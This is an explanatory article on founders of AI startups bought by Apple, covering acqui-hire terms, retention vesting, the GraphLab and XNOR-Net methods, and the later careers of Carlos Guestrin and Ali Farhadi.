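# Founders of AI startups acquired by Apple and their later careers

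## How Apple buys AI startups and takes in their founders

Apple has bought dozens of small artificial intelligence companies since 2010, when it bought the maker of the voice assistant Siri. The founders of these companies have gone on to careers both at Apple and elsewhere. The two best known are Carlos Guestrin of Turi, who has directed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) since February 2025, and Ali Farhadi of Xnor.ai, who became head of the Superintelligence team at Microsoft AI in 2026.

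Many of these deals were acqui-hires, in which the buyer acquires a company mainly to employ its staff. The buyer or the seller often shuts the product down afterward. In *Organizational Mismatch*, a Wharton School study, Kim (2020) gives two reasons to buy a company instead of offering jobs to its best engineers. The first is that people who have worked together for years are often worth more as a team than apart. The second is that an outsider usually can't tell which members of a team did the important work, and hiring all of them avoids having to guess.

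### What changes hands

Apple's purchase of Ascend.io, a California company, is a good example because the deal's main terms are public. Ascend.io (legally Ascension Labs) started in 2015 and sold software to data engineers, who collect a business's data and prepare it for analysis. Its latest product used AI agents to do the routine parts of that job. News of the deal came out at the end of October 2026, after the European Commission updated its public list of acquisitions. Bergmann (2026), in *Datenanalyse*, cites the news site AppleInsider as reporting that the deal had closed about four months earlier, on 30 June.

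*Apple acquires Sean Knapp’s Ascend.io* (Evans, 2026) quotes the terms from the Commission's website. Apple may "make employment offers to and hire certain employees" of Ascend.io, and it receives a non-exclusive license to the company's intellectual property and ownership of certain patents.

The word "certain" lets Apple choose whom it wants. The license lets Apple use what the team built, so engineers who join Apple can keep using their own methods. The license is non-exclusive, so other companies could in theory license the same technology, as Bergmann points out. But Apple now owns the patents and decides who else may use them.

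On these terms, Apple did not acquire Ascend.io itself, although headlines called the deal an acquisition. Ascend.io remains a separate business without some of its people, and it is closing. It wrote on its website that it was "winding down operations as we prepare for our next great adventure", without mentioning Apple. Customers that ran their data pipelines on its platform have to move them elsewhere. It is unclear from the published terms whether the chief executive, Sean Knapp, went to Apple. Evans thought Knapp would be good at explaining Apple's AI to the public, "assuming he joins".

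Apple used nearly the same structure for Animato, a Californian maker of avatar software for video calls and tutoring. According to ip fray's *Apple’s acqui-hire deal with AI avatar startup Animato includes patent applications*, the deal included a right to hire certain employees, a non-exclusive license and the company's patent applications. MacRumors (2026) reports that Animato's two App Store listings then disappeared and its Call Annie app shut down.

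Other recent deals were somewhat different. MacRumors' *Apple Acquiring SigScalr* (2026) reports that Apple agreed to take certain assets and hire employees from SigScalr, which made open-source software for monitoring large computer systems. In the smallest deal, Apple hired the only employee of invrs.io, which had some open-source tools for designing optical components, and bought some of its assets.

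Unlike a hosted service, open-source code can stay usable after an acquisition even if nobody maintains it. After Apple bought Kuzu, a Canadian database company, in October 2025, Kuzu's website went offline and its GitHub repository became a read-only archive. MacRumors' *Apple Acquires New Database App* (2026) calls this commonplace for Apple acquisitions. Users can still copy the code and build on it, but they can't expect fixes from the people who wrote it.

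### Retention terms

Engineers can resign the week after an acquisition closes, so acquirers offer retention pay, usually in shares released over several years, that an acquired founder or employee loses by leaving early. Kim puts the typical release period, or vesting schedule, at three to four years, often with a clause against working for competitors. Typically, nothing vests until the end of the first year.

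Suppose a founder receives $8 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, with that one-year wait at the start (the figures are invented). A founder who leaves after eleven months gets nothing. At twelve months, $2 million vests. By the third anniversary, $6 million has vested, and resigning would cost the founder the remaining $2 million, or more if the share price has risen. After the fourth anniversary, all of these shares have vested and no longer give the founder a reason to stay, although the employer may well have granted new ones by then.

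Vesting may explain why a founder leaves Apple after about four years, but that is an inference unless the founder has talked about it. Apple doesn't publish the terms it gives to acquired founders, and a founder who leaves around then may have waited for the last shares or may have just received a better offer.

### What Apple discloses

When Apple bought Turi in 2016, a spokesperson gave VentureBeat only the company's standard reply, that Apple "buys smaller technology companies from time to time" and that "we generally do not discuss our purpose or plans."

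The Digital Markets Act, a European Union law on the largest technology platforms, now requires Apple to disclose somewhat more. Apple must tell the European Commission about acquisitions in the digital sector, and the Commission publishes a short notice of each, but with a delay. Apple reported the invrs.io deal in October 2025, and the public learned of it in February 2026, after what MacRumors' *EU Reveals Apple Made a Tiny Acquisition Last Year* (2026) describes as a four-month waiting period. The SigScalr notice took from March to July 2026. There may therefore be deals from the autumn of 2026 that are not yet public.

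The notices also give little detail. They describe what Apple gets, but the coverage of Ascend.io and Kuzu gives no price for either, and Apple's purpose can only be guessed at. Bergmann guesses that Apple wants Ascend.io's technology for its own internal data. The notices don't cover Turi or Xnor.ai, because Apple bought both before the law existed.

Prices for these deals come mostly from the press. The $200 million usually given for Turi comes from GeekWire, the Seattle technology site that broke the story. Apple confirmed in January 2026 that it had bought Q.ai, an Israeli startup that reads facial movements, but did not disclose the price. Bloomberg's *Apple Buys Israeli AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements* (2026) takes its figure of nearly $2 billion from the Financial Times. Such figures probably reflect the rough size of a deal, but they are a poor guide to what a founder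 earned, because outsiders rarely know how much went to investors or whether the total includes shares meant to retain staff.

Apple publicly names its top executives and few people below them, so information about an acquired founder's job there often comes from the founder's own biography, on LinkedIn or a university page. For example, MacRumors used a LinkedIn profile to work out that the one employee at invrs.io was apparently its founder, Martin Schubert. A biography is generally good evidence for a founder's title and dates, but weaker evidence for how much influence they had, since they have reason to describe the job generously.

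### The organization that founders joined

Where a founder worked inside Apple depended a good deal on the year. In August 2016, weeks after the Turi deal, the online magazine Backchannel published the journalist Steven Levy's interviews with Apple executives about machine learning. Apple's machine learning specialists then worked within product teams, with no central division. In a passage that GeekWire reprinted, Craig Federighi, the head of software, told Levy that he wanted people with AI talent who were "really focused on delivering great experiences," and that Apple didn't buy AI companies to build up a "stable" of researchers.

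Eddy Cue, who ran Apple's internet services, said that Turi's technology and people were a good match for Apple, but would not be more specific. Levy expected outsiders to work out the purpose of the purchase from Apple's products in a year or two. They had learned in the same way what became of a small startup that Apple bought in 2013, coincidentally also named Cue, when Siri began to show some of the startup's predictive abilities. A founder's work might therefore reach a very large number of people without anyone outside Apple knowing whose it was.

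In 2018 Apple hired John Giannandrea, who had led search and AI at Google, and that summer it put Siri and its machine learning teams under him. By December he was a senior vice president reporting to the chief executive, Tim Cook. Turi's founders were already at Apple when this central group formed, while Xnor.ai's founders arrived in 2020, when it was well established.

Apple broke up the group in 2025. In March it moved Siri from Giannandrea to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset and now reported to Federighi. In December Apple announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire in the spring of 2026. Amar Subramanya, a new vice president of AI hired from Microsoft, took over the teams for AI models and machine learning research, also under Federighi, and other executives divided up the rest. The new structure looks more like Apple's in 2016 than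 in 2018, with AI again close to the people who ship software, though the model builders still had their own leader.

Staff kept leaving during the change. MacDailyNews' *Latest blow to Apple* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that four AI researchers and a senior Siri executive left within a few weeks around January 2026. Two of the researchers, Haoxuan You and Bailin Wang, joined Meta, and a third, Yinfei Yang, left to start a company. The executive, Stuart Bowers, went to Google DeepMind. Apple meanwhile continued to buy startups, in Bergmann's view to catch up in AI. Its new version of Siri was still having a difficult start in November 2026.

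### How long acquired employees stay

People often leave technology companies, so the useful comparison for departures after an acquisition is with others who joined the same employer at the same time. Kim made that comparison with confidential US Census records that link workers to employers. The sample covers about 3,700 high-tech startups, all less than ten years old, that other firms bought between 1990 and 2011. About 230,000 of their employees moved to the buyers. Kim compared them with 1.6 million regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same year, and in stricter tests matched workers with similar earnings, age and gender.

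In the first year after the year of the deal, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of comparable regular hires. (An earlier version of the study, described in Somers's *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* for MIT's business school, had 33% and 12%.) The gap narrowed over the next two years, presumably because the people who most disliked the new employer had already left. Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, matched more than 30 million résumés to acquisitions of venture-backed companies and also found much higher turnover among acquired staff.

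Kim's explanation is that most acquired workers, unlike ordinary hires, didn't choose their employer. To test this, Kim compared where people went when they left the startup and the buyer before the deal. If the startup's leavers were more likely than the buyer's to join other startups, Kim counted the pair as a mismatch. Acquired workers in mismatched deals were roughly 50% more likely to leave in the first year than those in better-matched ones. Mismatch made almost no difference to ordinary hires, as one would expect if choice is what matters.

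Kim also found that the best-paid quarter of acquired workers were especially likely to leave, but only from the second year, and suspects that they were waiting for shares to vest. Each startup a buyer had previously acquired reduced the departures associated with a mismatch by 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average departure rate of around 60%. Apple has bought many startups, so its record may be better than the average, but Kim reports no figures for individual buyers.

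The 34% figure may not hold for founders, because Kim left them out of the main sample, along with everyone else who joined a startup in its first quarter of operation. Kim did this because founders usually take part in the decision to sell, so the explanation about lack of choice doesn't fit them. The results hold up when Kim includes these early joiners, but they were only 13% of the acquired workers, so the combined figures could easily hide a very different pattern among founders. Founders also tend to receive most of the money from a sale, which makes it easier to leave, but they probably have the most valuable retention terms, which makes it harder. Kim couldn't see employment contracts and so couldn't separate the two effects. Kim also couldn't reliably tell resignations from dismissals.

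*Acqui-hires* (Karim, Boyacıoğlu and Özdemir, 2023) examines how buyers absorb the teams they acquire. Buyers tended to keep a team with disruptive know-how together inside an existing business unit and to give the founder a high-status position. Founders were more likely to leave early when the buyer's treatment of the team didn't suit its know-how, for instance when the buyer broke up a team with disruptive know-how.

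Employees of an acquired startup also seem more likely to stay when its founders do. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), the published version of the Census study, found that the turnover gap between acquired workers and ordinary hires was smaller where the founders remained, and also where the buyer ran the startup as a separate unit. The study doesn't settle why founders and employees tend to stay together. Employees may stay because the founders do, or they may all stay because the new employer is a good place to work.

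## Carlos Guestrin and the founders of Turi

Turi began as GraphLab, a project that Carlos Guestrin's research group started at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2009. Guestrin, then an associate professor, worked on machine learning with very large graphs. A graph is a set of items and the links between them, such as web pages and their hyperlinks, or shoppers and the products they buy. Existing software handled such data badly, so the group wrote its own, which Guestrin named after his Labrador retriever. The group released it as open source, "kind of as an afterthought," Guestrin said in a 2013 interview quoted by Xconomy.

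### How GraphLab works

The usual tool for very large datasets at the time was MapReduce, which divides a job into independent pieces, runs them on different machines and combines the results. This works well for counting the words on a billion web pages, because each page can be counted separately. Low, Bickson and colleagues (2010) explain in *GraphLab* that it works much less well on graphs, because the result for each item depends on the results for its neighbors. Many learning algorithms also process the same data repeatedly until the answer settles, which MapReduce cannot express directly.

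A GraphLab programmer stores data on the items and links and writes one small function that updates an item using its neighbors' data. The function can also put neighbors on a list of items to update later. GraphLab keeps taking items off the list and updating them, many at once if there are enough processors, until the list is empty.

Low, Bickson and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed GraphLab*, extended the system from one machine to many. Their running example is PageRank, a method of scoring web pages in which a page ranks highly if high-ranking pages link to it. The rank $r_i$ of page $i$ is

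$$r_i = (1-\alpha)\sum_{j \to i} w_{ji}\,r_j + \frac{\alpha}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of pages, $\alpha$ is the chance that a reader jumps to a random page instead of following a link, and $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the link from page $j$ to page $i$. The sum runs over every page $j$ that links to page $i$.

Suppose there are only four pages. B and D link to C, C links to A, and A links to B. Each page has one outgoing link, so every weight is 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, a page's new rank is 0.05 plus 0.8 times the total rank of the pages that link to it. All four pages start with a rank of 0.25 and are on the list in the order D, C, A, B. Whenever a page's rank changes by more than 0.01, the page it links to goes back on the list, unless it is already there.

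1. Nothing links to D, so its rank falls to 0.05.
2. C gets 0.05 + 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.05) = 0.29.
3. A gets 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.282.
4. B gets 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.282 = 0.276. This is a change of more than 0.01, so C goes back on the list.
5. C rises to 0.310, which puts A back on the list, and so on around the loop.

After nine updates the changes are below 0.01 and the list is empty. D needed one update and the other pages needed two or three. This method saves much more work on a real graph. When Low and colleagues ran PageRank this way, most pages needed only one update, and about 3% needed more than ten.

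GraphLab also saves time by always using the latest values. In step 2, it used D's new rank of 0.05, so its first estimate of C's rank was 0.29. A system that updates all pages at once from the previous round's values would have used D's old rank and given C 0.45, which is further from the exact answer of about 0.33.

When many processors work at once, one may read a rank while another is changing it. GraphLab therefore prevents conflicting updates to neighboring items, so the result is always one that a single processor could have reached alone. Without this protection, a movie recommendation algorithm that the group ran on Netflix data became unstable.

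On 64 machines rented from Amazon, GraphLab programs ran 20 to 60 times faster than equivalent programs on Hadoop, the open-source version of MapReduce. That was a fairly easy comparison, because Hadoop wasn't designed for this kind of repeated computation. GraphLab's more impressive result was matching carefully written programs in MPI, a lower-level tool that leaves the programmer to manage all communication between machines. In 2023, the 2012 paper won a Test of Time award from VLDB, a leading database conference.

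### The company

Guestrin moved to the University of Washington in 2012 to take one of two professorships that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had endowed with $2 million. In early 2013 he started a company, also called GraphLab, with Joseph Gonzalez, Danny Bickson, Haijie Gu and Yucheng Low. Low had been his doctoral student, and Low, Bickson and Gonzalez had co-written both GraphLab papers with him. The company spent a year in the university's startup incubator, where it grew from four employees to 23. It used none of the university's intellectual property, and the university held no shares in it.

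Turi's customers were developers who wanted to use machine learning but weren't specialists in it. Its main product, GraphLab Create, let them build systems that recommend products, detect fraud or predict which customers are about to leave. The software could handle data too large for the computer's memory because it kept its tables on disk and read in the parts it needed. Low was chief architect and helped build these single-machine tables and algorithms, according to *Yucheng Low*, a short biography from Carnegie Mellon University. The company had moved some way from the research project, which was about graphs and, by 2012, large clusters of machines, though it also sold a separate product, Turi Distributed, for work across several machines.

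Investors put in $6.75 million in 2013 and $18.5 million in January 2015. Vulcan Capital, the investment firm of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, co-led the second round. The company renamed itself Dato at about that time. Datto, a data backup firm in Connecticut, objected to the name, and after a long trademark dispute Dato became Turi shortly before Apple bought it. If the reported price of $200 million is right, Apple paid about eight times what investors had put in.

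### Guestrin's work at Apple

Apple kept the team together in Seattle. Two job advertisements that GeekWire quoted in August 2016 described Turi as "the new machine learning division at Apple", which would build tools for teams across the company. Its data scientists would advise product teams and build trial apps with them. This arrangement suited Apple, whose machine learning specialists were then spread among its products.

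Guestrin became Apple's director of machine learning, and by 2018 he was senior director of machine learning and AI. He kept his chair at the University of Washington, and part of his job at Apple was to strengthen its ties with researchers there. The Turi deal also paid for a $1 million professorship in his name at the university. 9to5Mac's *Apple expanding Seattle offices focused on AI and machine learning* quotes a GeekWire interview in which Guestrin said that supporting the university was important to him and his team.

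In early 2017 Guestrin was hiring as fast as he could find people who met his "high bar". In MacRumors' *Apple Expanding Seattle Hub Working on AI and Machine Learning* (2017), he describes a group that did research looking three to ten years ahead and also developed features for upcoming products. By April 2018 Apple had all or part of five floors in a Seattle tower, enough space for 350 to 475 people by GeekWire's estimate. That December Apple announced that it would expand to more than 1,000 employees in the city. Guestrin was not responsible for all of this growth, since Apple had opened the office after buying a networking startup in 2014, and its openings in 2018 included jobs in cloud computing and smart home products.

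The clearest public result of the acquisition is Turi Create, which Apple released as open-source software in December 2017. It resembles what the startup had sold. A developer who knows little about the algorithms can choose a task, such as classifying images, and the software trains a model for it. It could handle data including text, images, audio, video and sensor readings (MacRumors, 2017). Developers could export the finished model to Core ML, Apple's system for running trained models on the device itself instead of sending data to a server. Apple has since archived the project, and the last changes to its code date from November 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

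Guestrin has also talked about Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by recognizing its owner's face. Candy's podcast episode description, *Machine Learning with Carlos Guestrin*, mentions "the birth of the AI-driven Face ID" and other features that he and his team created. It's hard to tell from this how much of Face ID was their work. Apple introduced it in September 2017, only 13 months after buying Turi, so other teams had probably been developing it for some time. One of the podcast's hosts, Joe Hellerstein, co-authored the GraphLab papers.

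On the same podcast, Guestrin discussed distribution shift, which happens when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. For example, a face recognition model trained mostly on indoor pictures may do badly in bright sunlight. Engineers can test for sunlight if they think of it. According to the description, Guestrin lost sleep over the "unknown unknowns", the problems with data, privacy and user experience that nobody had thought of.

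Guestrin had made a related point at a GeekWire conference in 2018, while still at Apple. The makers of early photographic film treated white skin as the ideal, so people with other skin tones came out badly. Guestrin warned that developers could repeat this mistake with worse consequences if their training data left people out. GeekWire quoted him as saying, "The data that you use is not this abstract thing," because it shapes what users experience.

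### University projects

Some of Guestrin's best-known work had nothing to do with Apple, although short biographies tend not to separate it from his Apple work. His official Stanford University profile, *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin*, lists eight open-source projects from "his team" in a single sentence, but only one of them, Turi Create, was an Apple release.

Three of the others came out of the University of Washington. Tianqi Chen, a doctoral student, started XGBoost, which makes predictions by combining many small decision trees. LIME helps people understand why a model made a particular prediction. Guestrin published it in 2016 with Marco Ribeiro, a doctoral student, and Sameer Singh, then a postdoctoral researcher, according to TWIML AI's *Explaining the Predictions of Machine Learning Models with Carlos Guestrin*. TVM, which adapts trained models to run efficiently on different chips,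 led to OctoML, a Washington spinout that Guestrin advised. His work on TVM overlapped with his time at Apple, but he did it as a professor.

### The move to Stanford

Guestrin does not appear to have said publicly why he left Apple, and the date he left is uncertain. The earliest dated sign of his move to Stanford University is *Carlos Guestrin* (Habekoss, 2021), a faculty entry on SAIL's website dated 11 March 2021, about four and a half years after the sale. The entry is good evidence that Stanford had hired him by then, but he could still have been working for Apple, since he had already held both an Apple job and a university chair for years.

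The timing is consistent with his retention shares having finished vesting. But Guestrin had never given up academic work and had earned his doctorate at Stanford, so he may have wanted to be a full-time professor again. He has taught courses there on machine learning and on the ethics of AI.

Guestrin became director of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL) in February 2025, succeeding Christopher Manning, a specialist in language processing who had led it since 2018. At the same time, the lab became a joint laboratory of the computer science department and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which also works on policy and ethics. James Landay, HAI's co-director, argued in Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin Named Director of Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL)* (2025) that AI and human-centered AI should not be separate fields.

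In the Stanford HAI interview *Carlos Guestrin to Lead Stanford AI Lab* (2025), Guestrin called this "not a big change", since many of SAIL's 40 or more core faculty already worked with HAI or had received money from it. SAIL would keep control of its research and teaching and get help from HAI with communications, events and fundraising. Guestrin's plans for the lab were modest and general. He wanted to support junior faculty, keep the lab welcoming and get its ideas out into the world, and he said his job was to "shepherd the group to continue its mission."

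He was more specific about his own research, which is about whether people can trust AI systems. He said he can usually tell whether ChatGPT is right about AI, but when he asks about astrophysics, he gets an equally confident answer and can't tell whether it's right. This interest predates his time at Apple and goes back at least to the LIME paper, "Why Should I Trust You?"

Guestrin has also kept working with startups. According to The Stanford Daily's *Meet Stanford's most influential AI figures of 2025* (2026), he "has also served" as chief scientist at Virtue AI, an AI security company, and at Visual Layer. It is unclear from this wording whether he still held either job when the article came out in January 2026. He is a founder of Visual Layer, a Tel Aviv company whose software helps businesses organize and clean up large collections of images and video. This at least partly addresses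 the problem he described in 2018, because developers have to find out what is in their training data before they can fix it.

### The other founders

Guestrin started Visual Layer with Amir Alush and his Turi co-founder Danny Bickson. Zonebourse's *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin*, an undated investor listing, gives Bickson as chief executive since Visual Layer's incorporation. Joseph Gonzalez became a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Haijie Gu's later career is harder to trace. Guestrin and Yucheng Low worked for Apple, but it is unclear whether Bickson, Gonzalez or Gu did, so accounts of "Turi's founders" joining Apple do not necessarily refer to all five.

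Low spent nearly five years at Apple, where he worked on its internal machine learning systems, from storing data to running trained models. He left in 2021 and founded XetHub in Seattle with two other former Apple engineers, Ajit Banerjee and Rajat Arya. Arya had also worked at Turi. Madrona, one of Turi's first investors, led a $7.5 million investment in XetHub.

Large AI projects often have trouble with Git, the system programmers use to record every change to their code and collaborate on it, because it works poorly with the enormous files that hold datasets and trained models. XetHub made Git usable for collections measured in terabytes.

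In August 2024 Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets, bought XetHub and took on its 14 employees. It didn't disclose the price but told GeekWire it was its largest acquisition so far. According to OODA Loop, Hugging Face planned to close XetHub's platform, whose customers included the data analysis company Tableau, and build the platform's features into its own site. Low went to work on system design at Hugging Face.

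## Ali Farhadi and the founders of Xnor.ai

Xnor.ai, like Turi, was a Seattle startup that grew out of research on making machine learning faster. Its co-founder Ali Farhadi was also a professor at the University of Washington. In 2015 Farhadi joined the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had started a year earlier, to set up its computer vision team. There he and Mohammad Rastegari worked on running image recognition on small, cheap hardware. They founded Xnor.ai in 2016 to turn this work into a business.

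### How XNOR-Net works

Image recognition at the time relied on convolutional neural networks, which slide filters, small grids of numbers called weights, across an image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the image values beneath them and adds up the results. AlexNet, a well-known example, had 61 million weights, took up 249 megabytes and needed 1.5 billion operations to classify one image, which was too much for many small devices.

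Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *XNOR-Net*, replaced each weight with its sign, +1 or −1, and gave each filter a single scale to make up for the lost sizes. For a filter $W$ with $n$ weights, they looked for the signs $B$ and the positive scale $\alpha$ that bring $\alpha B$ as close as possible to $W$, which means minimizing

$$\lVert W-\alpha B\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 n - 2\alpha W^{\mathsf T}B + W^{\mathsf T}W$$

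Only the middle term depends on $B$, and the total is smallest when every entry of $B$ has the same sign as the weight it replaces. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero then gives

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |W_i|$$

so the best scale is the mean absolute weight.

For example, the filter (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.6) has signs (+1, −1, +1, −1) and a scale of (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.4, so the approximate filter is (0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4). If the image values beneath it are (0.8, −0.4, 0.6, 0.2), the exact result is 0.52. The approximate filter gives 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.2) = 0.64 and needs only one multiplication, at the end.

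The full XNOR-Net method treats the image values the same way. Their signs are (+1, −1, +1, +1) and their mean absolute value is 0.5. Two signs multiply to +1 if they match and −1 if they don't, so a computer can store each sign as one bit and compare the bits instead of multiplying. This comparison is called XNOR, and it outputs 1 when two bits are equal. Here three pairs match and one doesn't, so the products of the signs add up to 3 − 1 = 2, and the result is 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.4.

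Both estimates are off by 0.12. The network can partly make up for such errors because it uses the signs during training and learns to work with them. Until training ends, the program also keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, because each adjustment is tiny and would usually disappear if the program kept only the sign.

A sign takes one bit to store instead of the 32 bits of an ordinary weight, so the filters need about 32 times less memory. A processor could compare 64 signs in one step. In theory, this made a typical layer about 62 times faster, and Rastegari and colleagues achieved a speedup of 58 times in practice, excluding memory access time. They tested accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, by counting how often the network's top-ranked category was correct.

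| Network | Full precision | Signs for weights only | Signs for weights and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.8% | 44.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 60.8% | 51.2% |

The memory saving therefore did not reduce accuracy on AlexNet, but it reduced accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on ResNet-18, a newer network. The 58-fold speedup came with larger drops of 12 points on AlexNet and 18 on ResNet-18. This was still a large advance for 2016, because the best earlier method that reduced both weights and inputs to signs reached only 27.9% accuracy on AlexNet.

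### The sale to Apple

*Apple Reportedly Acquires Xnor* (Ward-Foxton, 2020) reports that Xnor.ai raised $14.6 million. The company's software ran on the device itself, and its customers included Wyze, which used the software in its home cameras to detect people. In January 2020 GeekWire reported that Apple had bought Xnor.ai for about $200 million. If that figure is right, Apple paid roughly 14 times what investors had put in, compared with about eight times for Turi.

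Farhadi later told The AI Economy (2024), a technology newsletter, that Xnor.ai had received several offers and that Apple's was "the one that made more sense for us." The companies were a good fit. Bloomberg News' *Apple acquires artificial intelligence company Xnor.ai* (2020) reports that Apple was already moving AI from data centers onto its devices to keep users' information more private and speed up processing.

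The sale was probably bad for Wyze. Xnor.ai abruptly canceled its contract with Wyze in November 2019, two months before news of the deal, and Financial IT's *Apple Buys Edge AI Experts Xnor.ai For a Reported $200 Million* (2020) attributes the cancellation to the sale. The timing makes this plausible, but it is an inference.

Apple also reportedly ended Xnor.ai's work for the US military. *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on 'Project Maven' After Acquisition*, by Wingfield and Gold in The Information, reported that the startup had worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze images from military drones. Google had pulled out of Maven after protests by its employees. The passage that 9to5Mac reprinted cites one unnamed "person familiar with the matter" as the source for Apple's decision. When Business Insider asked former investors, including Ai2, about the military work,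 they hesitated to comment. The report may well be true, since finding objects in images was one of the main uses of Xnor.ai's software, but the public evidence for it is thin.

### What the team did at Apple

Farhadi worked at Apple for about three and a half years. According to AI2 (2023), he led Apple's "next generation Machine Learning efforts." John Giannandrea was Apple's head of machine learning throughout that time, so GeekWire's shortened version, that Farhadi "most recently led Apple's machine learning initiatives," makes his role sound broader than it was. Farhadi declined to give The AI Economy specifics about his work at Apple, but hinted that some of it was already visible.

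In December 2023 Rastegari and colleagues at Apple published "LLM in a flash," a paper on running large language models on devices with too little working memory. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, which is more memory than most phones have. The method leaves the weights in the device's flash storage, which is larger but slower, and reads in only those the model is about to need. It also keeps the weights used for the last few words in memory, because the next word tends to need many of the same ones. A device could then run models up to twice the size of its available memory. XNOR-Net addressed much the same problem with a quite different technique. The paper came out five months after Farhadi left Apple, so Rastegari seems to have stayed longer.

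Sophie Lebrecht, who has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, worked with Farhadi at Xnor.ai and Apple. She then joined him at Ai2, where she became chief operating officer.

### Return to Ai2

Farhadi became chief executive of Ai2 on 31 July 2023, after the board had searched for nearly a year and considered more than 50 people. Unlike Guestrin, Farhadi gave a public reason for his move. In Ai2's announcement he said he "could not think of a better time to return," because the world needed AI research whose data, algorithms and models were open to everyone. A year later he told The AI Economy that he "couldn't say no to" the job, so he "dropped everything" he was working on.

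Retention terms don't explain very well when Farhadi left Apple. If his shares vested evenly over four years from the sale, he left about six months early and gave up roughly an eighth of them. If they vested over three years, he already had them all. Without his actual terms, his own explanation is the best evidence available.

Ai2 had announced its main project, a large language model called OLMo, before Farhadi arrived. Ed Lazowska, a board member, told GeekWire that OLMo was something "a university can't do and a company won't do." Under Farhadi, Ai2 concentrated on fewer, larger projects, and OLMo was the center of its work on open models. Ai2 also built Molmo, a family of models that handle images as well as text. It released 111 models in 2024, and by the time Farhadi left, it had released more than 300 models and related items, with over 33 million downloads.

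Many companies that describe their models as open release only the weights. Ai2 also releases the training data and code, so that outsiders can reproduce a model or change how it learns. Farhadi's test for open source was "I need to understand your work to the extent that I could change it." In the Associated Press's *AI nonprofit CEO says ‘closed nature’ of most artificial intelligence research hinders innovation*, he suggested that companies keep their training data secret because some of it may be "questionable" and because it is very valuable to them.

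Farhadi also thought openness mattered for safety. In a 2024 interview he called closing off AI "the most dangerous thing" that could happen to it, partly because outsiders could not then check or improve the models. He saw safety and bias mainly as technical problems that regulation could not solve until people understood the models better. He said he wasn't against regulation but that a bad policy would be much worse than none.

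The largest award of his tenure was $152 million over five years from the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia to build open models for scientific research. Noah Smith, another University of Washington professor, leads the project. The award is large for a research institute, but it comes to about $30 million a year, while the largest AI companies were spending billions.

### Why Farhadi left Ai2

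Ai2 announced on 12 March 2026 that Farhadi was stepping down, and his last day was the next day. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had discussed the change for about six months. Hilf said Farhadi wanted to do research on the largest models, and the board had to consider whether this was a good use of charitable money. It is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit," Hilf said. Farhadi's own statement that day praised Ai2's work but gave no reason for leaving.

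Ai2's funding was also changing. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Paul Allen's instructions. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its annual grant to Ai2 with money for individual proposals, and that it would probably favor practical applications over building new foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the fund was still developing its strategy. The unnamed sources' account fits Hilf's and suggests that Farhadi would have found it harder to fund large-scale model research if he had stayed.

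Later in March Farhadi joined Microsoft. He wrote on LinkedIn that he would be "exploring what becomes possible when AI is built from within a frontier ecosystem." He meant a company that has data, software and business customers as well as models. He kept his professorship, as he had while at Ai2.

### What Ai2 lost

Lebrecht, Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Molmo, went to Microsoft with Farhadi. GeekWire later found that at least ten people had made the move. The other six were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. The ten included the core of the OLMo team. Ai2, which has about 200 staff, accurately described the moves as "a small number of departures."

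The result was much like an acqui-hire, except that Microsoft didn't buy anything. Ai2 had already published OLMo's code and data, so Microsoft could have studied them without hiring anyone. The hiring gave Microsoft a group that had trained good models together on a small budget.

Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, took over as interim chief executive, as he had before Farhadi arrived. AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*, a profile with figures from August 2026, still lists him as interim. No successor appears in the headlines of Ai2's *Newsletter archive* up to November.

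Ai2 has kept releasing open models. In October it published new software for training large language models, and *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (Ai2, 1 December 2026) presents a fully open research agent with 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Tulu 3 405B, which Ai2 released under Farhadi. Some of Ai2's new funding is for applied work. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change.

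### Head of Microsoft's Superintelligence team

Farhadi is a corporate vice president at Microsoft AI (MAI), the division under Mustafa Suleyman, and heads its Superintelligence team. Microsoft formed the team in November 2025 to build its own frontier models and depend less on OpenAI. By August 2026 its models included MAI-Code-Flash for programming, MAI-Cyber-Flash for cybersecurity and MAI-Image for making pictures.

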